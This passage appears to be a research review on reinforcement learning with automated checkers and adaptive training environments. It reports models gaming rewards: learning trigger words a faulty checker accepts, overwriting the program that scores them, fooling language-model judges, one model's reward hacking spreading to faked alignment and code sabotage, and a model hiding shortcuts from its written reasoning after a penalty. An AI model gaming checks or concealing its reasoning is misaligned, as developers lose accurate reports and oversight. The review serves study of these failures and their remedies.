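Real checkers seldom make errors at random. For example, a checker that cannot match 0.5 with 1/2 will reject that answer every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on the question or the response. The policy cannot control some systematic errors, but others are exploitable, meaning that the policy can learn to trigger a false positive.

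| Kind of error | Example | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The checker flips a verdict by chance | Slower learning, and lower accuracy if training stops early |
| Systematic, but the policy cannot trigger it | The answer key is wrong for some questions | Gradual loss of accuracy, or little effect |
| Exploitable | The checker accepts any response that contains a certain phrase | True performance stalls or collapses |

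Wrong answer keys do more harm than early results suggested. A post by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) discusses earlier work in which training on answers that were supposedly all wrong lowered performance by only 5%. Many of those answers were right, and with a cleaner set of wrong answers, the drop exceeded 9%. Gupta and Joshi report that the same study took its wrong answers from the model's own mistakes. The average drop across five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

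This is consistent with the tolerance that Lv and colleagues found. When they reversed a question's rewards, all kinds of wrong answers earned credit, so no particular mistake gained much. When the wrong answer key comes from the model's own errors, training rewards one mistake that the model is already inclined to make.

### Planted triggers

To compare error patterns, Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which can be checked perfectly, and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. They trained two models on fresh problems for 500 steps. One faulty checker accepted every response that contained the word "python", whether or not the answer was right, and another did the same for "Certainly". The table shows pass@1, the share of single attempts that were truly right.

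| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
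| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the policies opened with it and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. When it was "python", they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output instead of doing the arithmetic. Both models ended up far worse than before training.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to the rollouts containing the trigger. Suppose two of eight rollouts are right. The true advantage is then +1.73 for each right rollout and −0.58 for each wrong one. If the trigger appears in one right rollout and two wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58) / 3 = +0.19. If it appears only in wrong rollouts, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

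They then trained models with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The last two phrases are almost equally associated with wrong answers, but only the more common one ruined the policy. The rarer one faded during training, which Egashira and colleagues attribute to the reward for right answers not reinforcing it. Phrases that tend to accompany right answers spread even if they start out rare. Once such a phrase has spread, nearly every response earns a reward of 1, so the rewards within groups have zero variance and true accuracy stops improving.

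A checker's initial error rate would not have predicted these outcomes. The same was true in an experiment with numerical tolerances. Egashira and colleagues took a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one and removed one side of the tolerated range. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but gave worse results, apparently because it pushed the policy to keep overestimating or keep underestimating.

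The effect also depended on how reliably the trigger worked. When the "python" trigger worked only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policies did not use the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. This is a little surprising, since a trigger that works half the time earns more reward than arithmetic that is right a fifth of the time. Perhaps the policies became good at arithmetic before they had produced the trigger often enough for it to be reinforced.

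A policy also has to produce a trigger by chance before it can exploit it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty checker did not harm it. A larger model, OLMo3-32B, behaved like the two models in the table.

Policies can learn to avoid systematic false negatives, but in doing so they can also learn odd behaviour that isn't part of the task. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to write English that the language detector misclassified. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though late.

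### Leaky tests and a gamed judge

The planted triggers show what can happen, but their designers chose them for their effects. Rajan audited coding environments and found natural faults in their tests, but did not train a model in those environments. Zhang (2026) studied training with naturally faulty tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps with the same settings. One copy's rewards came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from about 105 generated tests per task. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds and registered the main analysis in advance.

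The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On held-out tasks scored with the larger set of tests, the policy trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained on the weak tests. The upper 95% confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points. Two other small models gave similar results.

The policy does not seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. False positives were as common in the first training steps as later, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The wrong programs looked like real attempts to solve the tasks. All 55 programs in the largest category that Zhang examined were different, so the policy had no single trick to reuse across tasks. The result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks, and a stronger policy might find more to exploit in a longer run.

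A language-model judge can be exploited more broadly, because one pattern may fool it on every question. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based checker and, in some runs, a second model that reviewed the answers the rules rejected. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the rules alone, and adding a general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters as the reviewer raised this to 57.3%.

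They then fine-tuned that reviewer to judge answers more accurately. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. During training, however, the policy learned to produce patterns that the improved reviewer wrongly accepted, and the best saved version of the policy reached only 55.6%. According to Gupta and Joshi, the training reward diverged at about step 450 from the verdicts of GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used as a reference.

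A judge's performance on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will resist a policy that learns to exploit its weaknesses. Huang and colleagues found that meaningless text could fool all the judges that wrote out their reasoning. Judges that returned only a verdict were much more robust, and a policy trained with one showed no reward hacking. In another study, which Gupta and Joshi review, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted.

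### The dispute over spurious rewards

In a study by Shao and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, even though a policy should learn nothing when J is 0. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

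Researchers have proposed three explanations. The first, from Shao and colleagues, concerns clipping, the limit on how far one batch can change a token's probability. If the limit is a rise of one fifth, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while a token at 90% would reach 100% before hitting the limit. Without clipping, random updates should cancel out on average. Clipping restricts rare tokens more, so it favours what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards strengthened this useful habit.

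*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the effect to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems before. According to Gupta and Joshi, when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

The third explanation is that strong models can improve under almost any reward. Its proponents calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and report gains in models outside the Qwen family. In an experiment that fits this view, Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking any answers. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, then fell because its responses grew so long that they hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

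These explanations are compatible. Clipping could strengthen whatever a model already does, and on an old benchmark that may include recalling solutions. Contamination best explains the difference between old and new tests, but it does not explain gains in other model families. Training several families, with and without clipping, on problems written after the models were released would help separate the causes.

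The dispute also affects the other evidence in this field, because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. If random rewards can produce a large gain, a gain under a noisy checker does not show that the policy learned anything from the checker, so a run with random rewards is a useful control.

### When hacking spreads beyond the task

Reward hacking can start from very few examples. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models first learned from another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Hacking can also take hold after early attempts fail. In another study, the policy could overwrite the program that scored it. Its first attempts failed and became less common, but later ones succeeded, and one model ended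 up hacking in 99.9% of its rollouts.

A policy that learns to exploit a faulty checker may also misbehave in unrelated situations. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on coding environments that the company had used in real training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat in such environments, either in documents or in the prompt, and then trained it in them. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code, although the training had not rewarded those acts.

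Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but the misconduct continued when it worked as an agent. Three remedies worked: preventing the reward hacking, using more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt tells the model that exploiting the environment is acceptable. With this prompt, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misconduct did not follow. This suggests that the spread of misconduct depends on whether the model treats the hack as wrong. Zhang makes a related point about weak MBPP tests. A program that passes them by an honest mistake involves no cheating, so Anthropic's result may not apply to it.

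Developers can look for hacking in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but penalizing what they find can make that reasoning less useful as evidence of what the model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, and the share of its shortcuts that it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

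### Matching the remedy to the error

If a checker's errors are random and their rates are known, replacing each reward r with (r − a)/J restores the correct average. Here a is the share of wrong responses the checker accepts, b is the share of right responses it rejects, and J = 1 − a − b. For a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, an accepted response gets 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. Right responses then average 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 ≈ 1, and wrong ones average 0. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel the correction, so Gupta and Joshi note that the correction must come after that step. Egashira and colleagues regard one such correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. In one study with real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

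A different approach reduces the weight of groups in which one wrong verdict could dominate the update. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) tests it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With an assumed error rate of 10%, accuracy rose from 49% to 54% within 50 steps, while ordinary GRPO levelled off at 51% to 52%. The result needs confirmation on other models because the spurious-reward dispute centres on this one.

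Neither approach repairs a wrong answer key. Bridgewater reports that current algorithmic improvements did not prevent the damage, and Gupta and Joshi found that only rechecking the answers prevented it.

If a rule-based checker rejects too many right answers, a second verifier can review the rejections. Huang and colleagues' second verifier added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. Another system in Gupta and Joshi's survey gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per step by only 6%. However, a second verifier may introduce exploitable false positives that the rules did not have. Developers can retrain a judge on patterns known to fool it. In one study, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42, but a new search still found patterns that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

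Stricter tests directly reduce false positives in programming tasks. Zhang shows that builders can find the worst tests before training with little compute. Sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running them on both the weak and the stricter tests predicted well where the weak tests would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of those rewards. In Zhang's experiment, such repairs would have made the training reward more accurate without improving the policy much. They should matter more where the policy can learn a way of passing weak tests that works across tasks.

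For exploitable errors, Egashira and colleagues tried using a perfect checker, or oracle, on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten largely rescued the runs that had stalled, but the runs that collapsed needed it on every second step. The policies usually kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty checker then accepted every response, so on ordinary steps every response in a group got the same reward and the policy did not update. Nearly all the learning therefore came from the oracle. If the oracle is a human expert or an expensive model, using it on half of all steps may cost too much.

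Developers can also use an oracle on a small sample only to monitor training. If the training reward rises while the oracle score stays flat or falls, this suggests that the policy is exploiting the checker, whatever triggered the exploitation. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both scores and measuring the checker's error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. Of the 58 studies they review, only seven tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

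## Why a fixed set of problems stops teaching

Once the policy solves a problem every time, it learns nothing more from that problem, even with a perfect checker, because the rewards within each group of rollouts have zero variance. Some researchers have therefore built environments that change during training.

A static environment draws its problems from the same distribution throughout training. The questions that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero are static in this sense, and so is a subset-sum generator fixed at difficulty 5, even though it never runs out of new lists. An adaptive environment shifts its distribution according to the policy's measured performance, for instance by lengthening the lists once the pass rate reaches 90%. In co-evolution, the policy and the generator of its environments change in response to each other.

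An environment can be verifiable without being adaptive, as with a fixed list of arithmetic questions. The environment Kim and colleagues use is adaptive but not verifiable, because a language-model judge scores responses with a rubric. The judge also acts as a tutor. At the start of each epoch, it compares two of the policy's responses to each prompt. If it rates them equally good, it adds a requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric. The policy's average score on three instruction-following benchmarks rose from 49.1 to 52.0, compared with 50.5 when the prompts stayed fixed.

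### Five premises

The argument for changing environments rests on five premises:

1. On a fixed set of problems, useful variation in the reward shrinks as the policy improves.
2. An environment can measure difficulty and move it to follow the policy.
3. Training near the policy's current limit teaches more for the same compute.
4. The reward stays correct while the environment changes.
5. What the policy learns carries over to other tasks.

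The argument depends on all five premises. An environment could keep its problems at the right difficulty and still reward wrong answers, or produce a policy that excels at generated puzzles but is no better at anything else. The rest of this section tests the first premise, and later sections test the others in order.

### The chance of a mixed group

At a pass rate of p, all G rollouts in a group are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, with both right and wrong rollouts, is therefore

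U = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

*ThinkPrior* (2026) calls this the problem's learnability. For groups of eight, it changes with the pass rate as follows:

| Pass rate p | Chance of a mixed group | Groups generated per mixed group | Reward variance p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 94% | 1.1 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 8% | 13 | 0.01 |

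If the policy solves each of 1,000 problems half the time, one pass over them gives about 992 mixed groups. Once it solves each of them 99% of the time, another pass gives about 77.

The formula is symmetrical, so improvement on a hard problem has the opposite effect. As the pass rate rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the chance of a mixed group rises from 34% to 99%. A set of hard problems can therefore become more useful at first as the model improves, then less useful.

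### Which pass rate to aim for

A pass rate of one half also gives the largest updates. In Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, the advantage is about 1 − p for a right rollout and −p for a wrong one. Right rollouts occur with probability p, so the average squared advantage is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

*Prompt replay* (2026) derives that, other things being equal, the expected improvement from a small training step is proportional to the variance of the reward. For a pass/fail reward, this variance is p(1 − p), where p is the problem's pass rate. A problem with a pass rate of 0.99 therefore gives about 4% of the expected improvement of one with a pass rate of 0.5.

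Standard GRPO weights problems by the square root of the variance, which falls more slowly than the variance itself as problems become very easy or very hard. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems. Very easy and very hard problems receive 24.7% of the total weight under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO.

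Some designers still aim for pass rates below one half, partly because they care about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so raising p increases it most when p is low. The weight of a problem becomes k · p(1 − p)^k, which peaks at p = 1/(k + 1). The best pass rate is therefore one half for a single attempt and one quarter for three. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) tested different weightings on models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Pass@100 was highest when the weighting favoured problems with pass rates between 0.25 and 0.4.

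Easy problems also stop being useful quickly. *QUBRIC* (2026), which trains with rubrics, keeps tasks with pass rates between 20% and 50%, because the policy masters easier ones almost immediately. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) keeps tasks with pass rates above zero and up to 80%, or up to 40% for instruction following. The best difficulty may change during training. In controlled experiments, *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) finds that easier questions help more early on, and harder ones help more once progress has levelled off.

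Direct tests do not clearly favour a lower target success rate. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) compares targets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on a number puzzle, and 0.5 works best. The 0.3 target selected too many problems that the policy could not solve at all. *QUBRIC*'s harder band of 10% to 30% also did worst of the three it tried, though it left only 3,500 training examples. Removing QUBRIC's filter lowered the score on one benchmark by 6.8 points, a bigger effect than moving the band, so avoiding the extremes seems to matter more than the exact target.

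### How quickly real collections run out

*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that as Qwen2.5-32B trained on a fixed set of 17,000 math problems, the share it solved in every rollout kept rising, as the first premise implies. Each batch therefore contained fewer useful problems.

A large and varied collection of problems wastes rollouts from the start. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* calculates from Llama-3.1-8B's measured pass rates on Big-Math that 44% of groups of eight rollouts would have zero reward variance, and so give no training signal. With groups of 64, 17% would still give none, so solving this by generating more rollouts per problem would take a lot of compute.

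*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* trains Qwen3-1.7B on 37,970 problems. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 34.3% of them and succeeded in all eight on 17.1%. With problems picked at random, the share of groups wasted because they had zero variance stayed near 48% for 1,000 steps. But the run used only eight problems per step, so it covered about a fifth of the collection, and accuracy rose by only about three points. The run therefore does not test the first premise, which concerns a policy that improves substantially.

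A fixed set of problems can lose its training signal as the policy masters the easier ones, without gaining much from those that were too hard at first. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) identified 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B failed in all 64 attempts, then trained it on the full set of 2,000 problems that included them. After 1,200 steps, the policy still failed all eight attempts on more than three quarters of the 147.

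### Discarding the groups that teach nothing

The problems themselves may not have to change. A large collection may still contain plenty of problems of the right difficulty, and the training program could pick them out.

*DAPO* does this with dynamic sampling. The program draws a batch of problems, generates 16 rollouts for each and scores them. It discards every group whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, and draws more problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. Then it updates the policy. Adding dynamic sampling to the rest of the recipe raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 42 to 50. *DAPO* also reports that training with dynamic sampling reaches the same performance faster, so some of the eight-point gain may reflect faster training.

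Generating the discarded rollouts still takes compute. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating up to three to nine times as many samples per batch. *DAPO* argues that the extra work need not slow training, because in many systems most of the generation time is spent waiting for a few very long responses. This holds only if the hardware would otherwise be idle. The amount of extra work also rises as the policy improves. At a pass rate of 0.99, the program has to generate about 13 groups of eight, on average, to find one it can use.

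*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling confines training to problems of medium difficulty, since hard problems rarely produce a group of rollouts with both successes and failures. It gives hard problems more rollouts, which helps if a success is rare but possible.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a run in which accuracy peaked at about step 75 and dynamic sampling then held back further improvement. The paper attributes this to the filter, which it says can remove the right responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. But *DAPO*'s rule keeps or discards all the responses to a prompt together, so that explanation does not fit and the cause remains unclear.

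### Predicting pass rates before generation

A program can avoid generating useless groups if it can predict which problems will give mixed rewards. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* sorts its problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. For each bin, it keeps an estimate of how much rewards vary within a group, and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty.

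To choose a problem, the program draws a random value for each bin based on the bin's estimate and its uncertainty. It takes a problem from the bin with the highest value, scores the rollouts, and updates that bin's estimate. This is Thompson sampling, a standard way to choose among options of uncertain value. The uncertainty of unused bins grows, so the program eventually tries them again and can detect when problems that were too hard have become useful.

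The experiment covers ten ways of dividing a step's rollouts among problems, with the learning rate tuned for each method. The untrained model's accuracy is 37.5%. Uniform sampling, which picks problems at random, raises it by at most 4.1 points, and Thompson sampling by at most 5.4. Averaged over all ten arrangements, Thompson sampling's advantage is only 0.64 points, and it does worse than uniform sampling in three of them.

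With eight problems per step and eight rollouts for each, the selection methods compare as follows:

| Selection method | Accuracy | Zero-variance groups used in training | Rollouts generated per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
| One filter before training | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
| Fixed preference for harder, solvable problems | 41.6% | 19% | 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
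| Dynamic sampling | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

Each accuracy is the average of two runs, and single runs vary by about 0.8 points, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain. Filtering the problems once before training gives about half the advantage of Thompson sampling, which weakens the case for tracking the policy closely during training.

The rollout counts also leave out the initial sorting, which took 303,760 rollouts, nearly nine times as many as dynamic sampling generated in its whole run. Sorting is worthwhile only if many runs share the result. *ThinkPrior* tries to predict difficulty without any rollouts.

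Across the ten arrangements, the share of zero-variance groups removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy, so removing them does not by itself explain the gains. Thompson sampling made the policy more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but did not increase the number it could solve at least once in 16 attempts.

### Curricula over fixed data

A curriculum controls the order in which the policy trains on problems. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a larger model to estimate the difficulty of about 1.4 million science questions. They discarded the 413,000 that it answered correctly in all eight attempts. Training began with questions that the larger model got right six or seven times. After each epoch, they replaced every question on which the policy's accuracy exceeded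 0.9 with one of the easiest questions not yet used.

A policy that moves on to harder problems may forget how to solve the easier ones. *AdaCuRL* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds harder groups of problems without removing the earlier ones. It adds a group when the policy does well enough on the newest one. After a full round of training, it measures the problems' difficulty again with the improved policy, so problems that were once too hard can be included.

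The order of training affects what the policy retains, but it cannot add kinds of problem that the training set lacks. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) tests this on logic tasks. Leaving hard problems until last helped, which the paper attributes to the policy best retaining what it practised most recently.

Pass rates also leave out much of what makes a problem worth practising. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) shows that always choosing the task on which the policy is improving fastest is optimal if all tasks matter equally, practice on one does not affect the others, and practice now does not affect later learning. A language model uses the same parameters for every task, so practice on one usually does affect others. A problem of less suitable difficulty may therefore be the better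 choice if it prepares the policy for many later tasks and the problem of ideal difficulty teaches nothing useful elsewhere.

### Faster learning or a higher ceiling

Better problem selection could raise the accuracy a policy eventually reaches, or only help it reach the same accuracy sooner. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes these effects by fitting a curve to accuracy as compute increases. In runs of up to about 4,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model, two filters raised the estimated accuracy ceiling. One left zero-variance groups out of the update's average, and the other permanently dropped problems once their pass rate reached 0.9.

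The same work then combined its best design choices and reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how efficiently they reached it. Filtering may affect the ceiling less than the shorter runs suggested, or other parts of the combined recipe may have compensated for a missing filter.

Selecting problems by Thompson sampling gave mixed results. On mathematics, it was still more than a point ahead of uniform sampling after 1,000 steps. On a financial research task with graded rewards, it roughly matched uniform sampling's final score with 45% of the rollouts, but did not improve with further training. Only 1.1% of groups on that task had zero variance, so selection had little waste to remove.

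Other experiments also found small differences in final accuracy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that training three models on problems of medium difficulty gained 0.5 to 1 point over training on the full set. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines filters that remove problems as too hard. Of 1,023 problems, 218 were flagged with all five random seeds and 404 with at least one. Removing the 404 discarded over five times as much usable signal as removing the 218, but the choice between them did not necessarily change held-out accuracy much. By contrast, Zeng and colleagues found that static difficulty consistently did worse than adaptive difficulty in their generated environments.

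### What selection cannot do

Selection only moves rollouts towards problems that still give mixed rewards. If the policy always solves every problem in the collection, no such problems remain, and dynamic sampling can never fill its batch.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) studied a situation close to this in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already succeeded in 82.6% of its attempts at the 7,500 training problems in MATH, trained it on different problem sets, and measured its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

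| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6% |
| All of MATH | 40.9% |
| 2,147 MATH problems solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts | 40.7% |
| 2,147 new problems solved about half the time | 44.0% |
| The same 2,147 MATH problems, starting from partial wrong solutions | 44.5% |

The new problems came from a harder collection, which may account for some of their advantage. That difference doesn't affect the comparison between the third and last rows, which use the same MATH problems. For each problem in the last row, the researchers took one of the model's rare wrong solutions and cut it off at a point from which the model could continue to the right answer about half the time. Aiming for a success rate of a quarter or three quarters worked nearly as well.

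Progress eventually levelled off with these partial solutions too. Collecting new mistakes from the improved model produced further gains, so the altered problems also had to change as the policy improved.

Zhu and Han did something similar for problems that were too hard, adding the opening steps of a stronger model's solution to the prompt and gradually withdrawing them as the policy improved. With a quarter of the steps supplied, Qwen3-1.7B solved 34% of the 147 problems at least once in eight attempts, up from 2.2%. Training on 128 of these problems with the best version of their method gave an average of 47.3% on nine benchmarks, compared with 44.3% for ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems. Part of that gain may come from the stronger model's solutions, which ordinary GRPO did not have.

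In both experiments, the prompts changed to suit the policy while the stored answers stayed the same. This made the environment adaptive even though the collection was fixed.

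## Environments that raise their difficulty by rule

Cutting off old solutions at the right point can keep a fixed collection useful, but someone has to find that point for every problem. An environment that generates its own problems can more easily match their difficulty to the policy's ability. Its designers include a difficulty setting, which the training program raises when the policy does well, while the code that generates and checks the problems stays the same. Such environments therefore offer a fairly clean test of the premises that an environment can measure difficulty and adjust it as the policy improves, and that training near the policy's limit teaches more for the same compute.

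### How RLVE moves the difficulty

The main example is RLVE, short for reinforcement learning with adaptive verifiable environments. Zeng and colleagues built 400 environments for it by hand, including the sorting, Sudoku and antiderivative tasks described earlier. Each environment has its own range of difficulty levels, which RLVE updates as follows:

1. The range starts with level 0 only.
2. To produce a problem, the training program picks an environment at random, then picks a level at random from that environment's range.
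3. The policy makes 16 attempts. If the problem came from the top level of the range, the program adds 16 to b, the number of attempts at that level, and adds the number of correct attempts to a.
4. Once b reaches 128, which takes eight problems, the program compares a/b with a threshold of 90%.
5. If a/b is at least 90%, the program adds the next level to the range. If the range then holds more than four levels, the program drops the lowest one.
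6. The program resets a and b to zero, whether or not the range has changed.

Suppose an environment's range is levels 3 to 6. Only attempts at level 6 count towards the decision.

| Correct attempts at level 6, out of 128 | Share | New range |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 85.9% | 3 to 6 |
| 115 | 89.8% | 3 to 6 |
| 116 | 90.6% | 4 to 7 |

A threshold of 90% can be reasonable even though problems with a pass rate of one half give the largest updates. When the policy reaches the threshold, it moves to a new top level, where its pass rate can be much lower. Problems near the threshold are also still useful. With 16 attempts at a pass rate of 0.9, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 81%. Dynamic sampling discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

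Under this rule, difficulty rises some time after the policy improves. In the runs with 400 environments, the program draws 384 problems at a time, or about one per environment. Once an environment's range covers four difficulty levels, only a quarter of its problems come from the top level, so collecting eight top-level problems takes about 33 training steps if each step needs only one such draw.

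RLVE also never lowers a range, so a policy that later gets worse at a task still receives the harder problems. If the policy's true accuracy at the top level is 85% and its attempts are independent, it has about a 4% chance of reaching 116 correct answers by luck in one check, and about a one in three chance of doing so at least once in ten checks. The practical threshold is therefore somewhat below 90%.

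### Making each level contain the one below

The rule works only if higher levels are harder. Zeng and colleagues try to ensure this by designing each level so that a policy that can solve every problem in it can also solve every problem in the level below. In sorting, higher levels have longer lists. A policy that can sort any six numbers can sort any five by adding a number smaller than the rest, sorting all six and removing the first. For antiderivatives, the level sets the size of the expression. A policy that can integrate the larger expression f + 1 can also integrate f, because the two answers differ only by x.

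By this argument, a higher level must contain problems at least as hard as those at lower levels, but the generator draws problems at random and may not pick the hard ones. In one RLVE environment, the model is given a list of one-way connections between points and must find a route that visits every point exactly once. Level d has d + 3 points. The generator creates one such route, then adds more connections at random.

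Each level contains the one below it, because the generator can add a point that connects to all the others but has no connections leading back to it. Every route must then start at the new point, and the rest of the route solves the smaller problem. However, difficulty also depends on the number of connections. With five points and eight connections, most of the 120 possible orders fail and the policy has to search, whereas any order works when ten points have every possible connection. A level 7 problem can be easier than a level 2 problem unless the generator also controls how many connections it adds.

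### Adaptive against fixed difficulty

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on sorting and, in separate runs, on multiplication, where higher levels have more digits. They compared the adaptive rule with three fixed ranges: levels 0 to 1, 0 to 20, and 0 to 100. When a fixed range was easy enough to master, the share of useful groups fell to zero and learning stopped. When the range was too hard to master, useful groups remained but were much rarer than in the adaptive run, and the policy learned less.

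The comparison with levels 0 to 20 is the most convincing, because the test problems for each task came from almost exactly those levels. The adaptive run did as well or better, even though the fixed run had trained on the same mix of problems as the test. The fixed run on levels 0 to 100 was a weaker baseline. The list has roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers at level d, which is about 20 at level 20 but about 41,000 at level 100. The policy could write at most 8,192 tokens, so by that formula at least one level in six was impossible to answer.

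Finding a good fixed difficulty range by hand is much harder for hundreds of tasks than for one. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 steps, the top levels ranged from 0 in some environments to 12 in others, so the same level can be much harder in one environment than in another. A fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment covered all of these levels, but all four models did worse with it than with the adaptive rule on 50 environments kept out of training.

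But the test may have favoured the adaptive runs because its problems came from levels 0 to 4. The adaptive runs started at level 0 and worked upwards, while only about a quarter of the problems in the fixed runs came from levels 0 to 4. A stricter control would be to train a second copy of the model on the same problems as an adaptive run, but in random order. If the second copy did equally well, the benefit would come from the mix of problems rather than from following the policy.

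A smaller experiment supports the adaptive approach on one task. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, present a library of more than 100 generators with adjustable difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and adding a letter whenever performance exceeded 70% over 20 steps. They trained a second copy on words of all lengths from the start. Both copies received one pass through the data. On 500 held-out words, the first copy did better, even on the longest words.

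### Two larger runs

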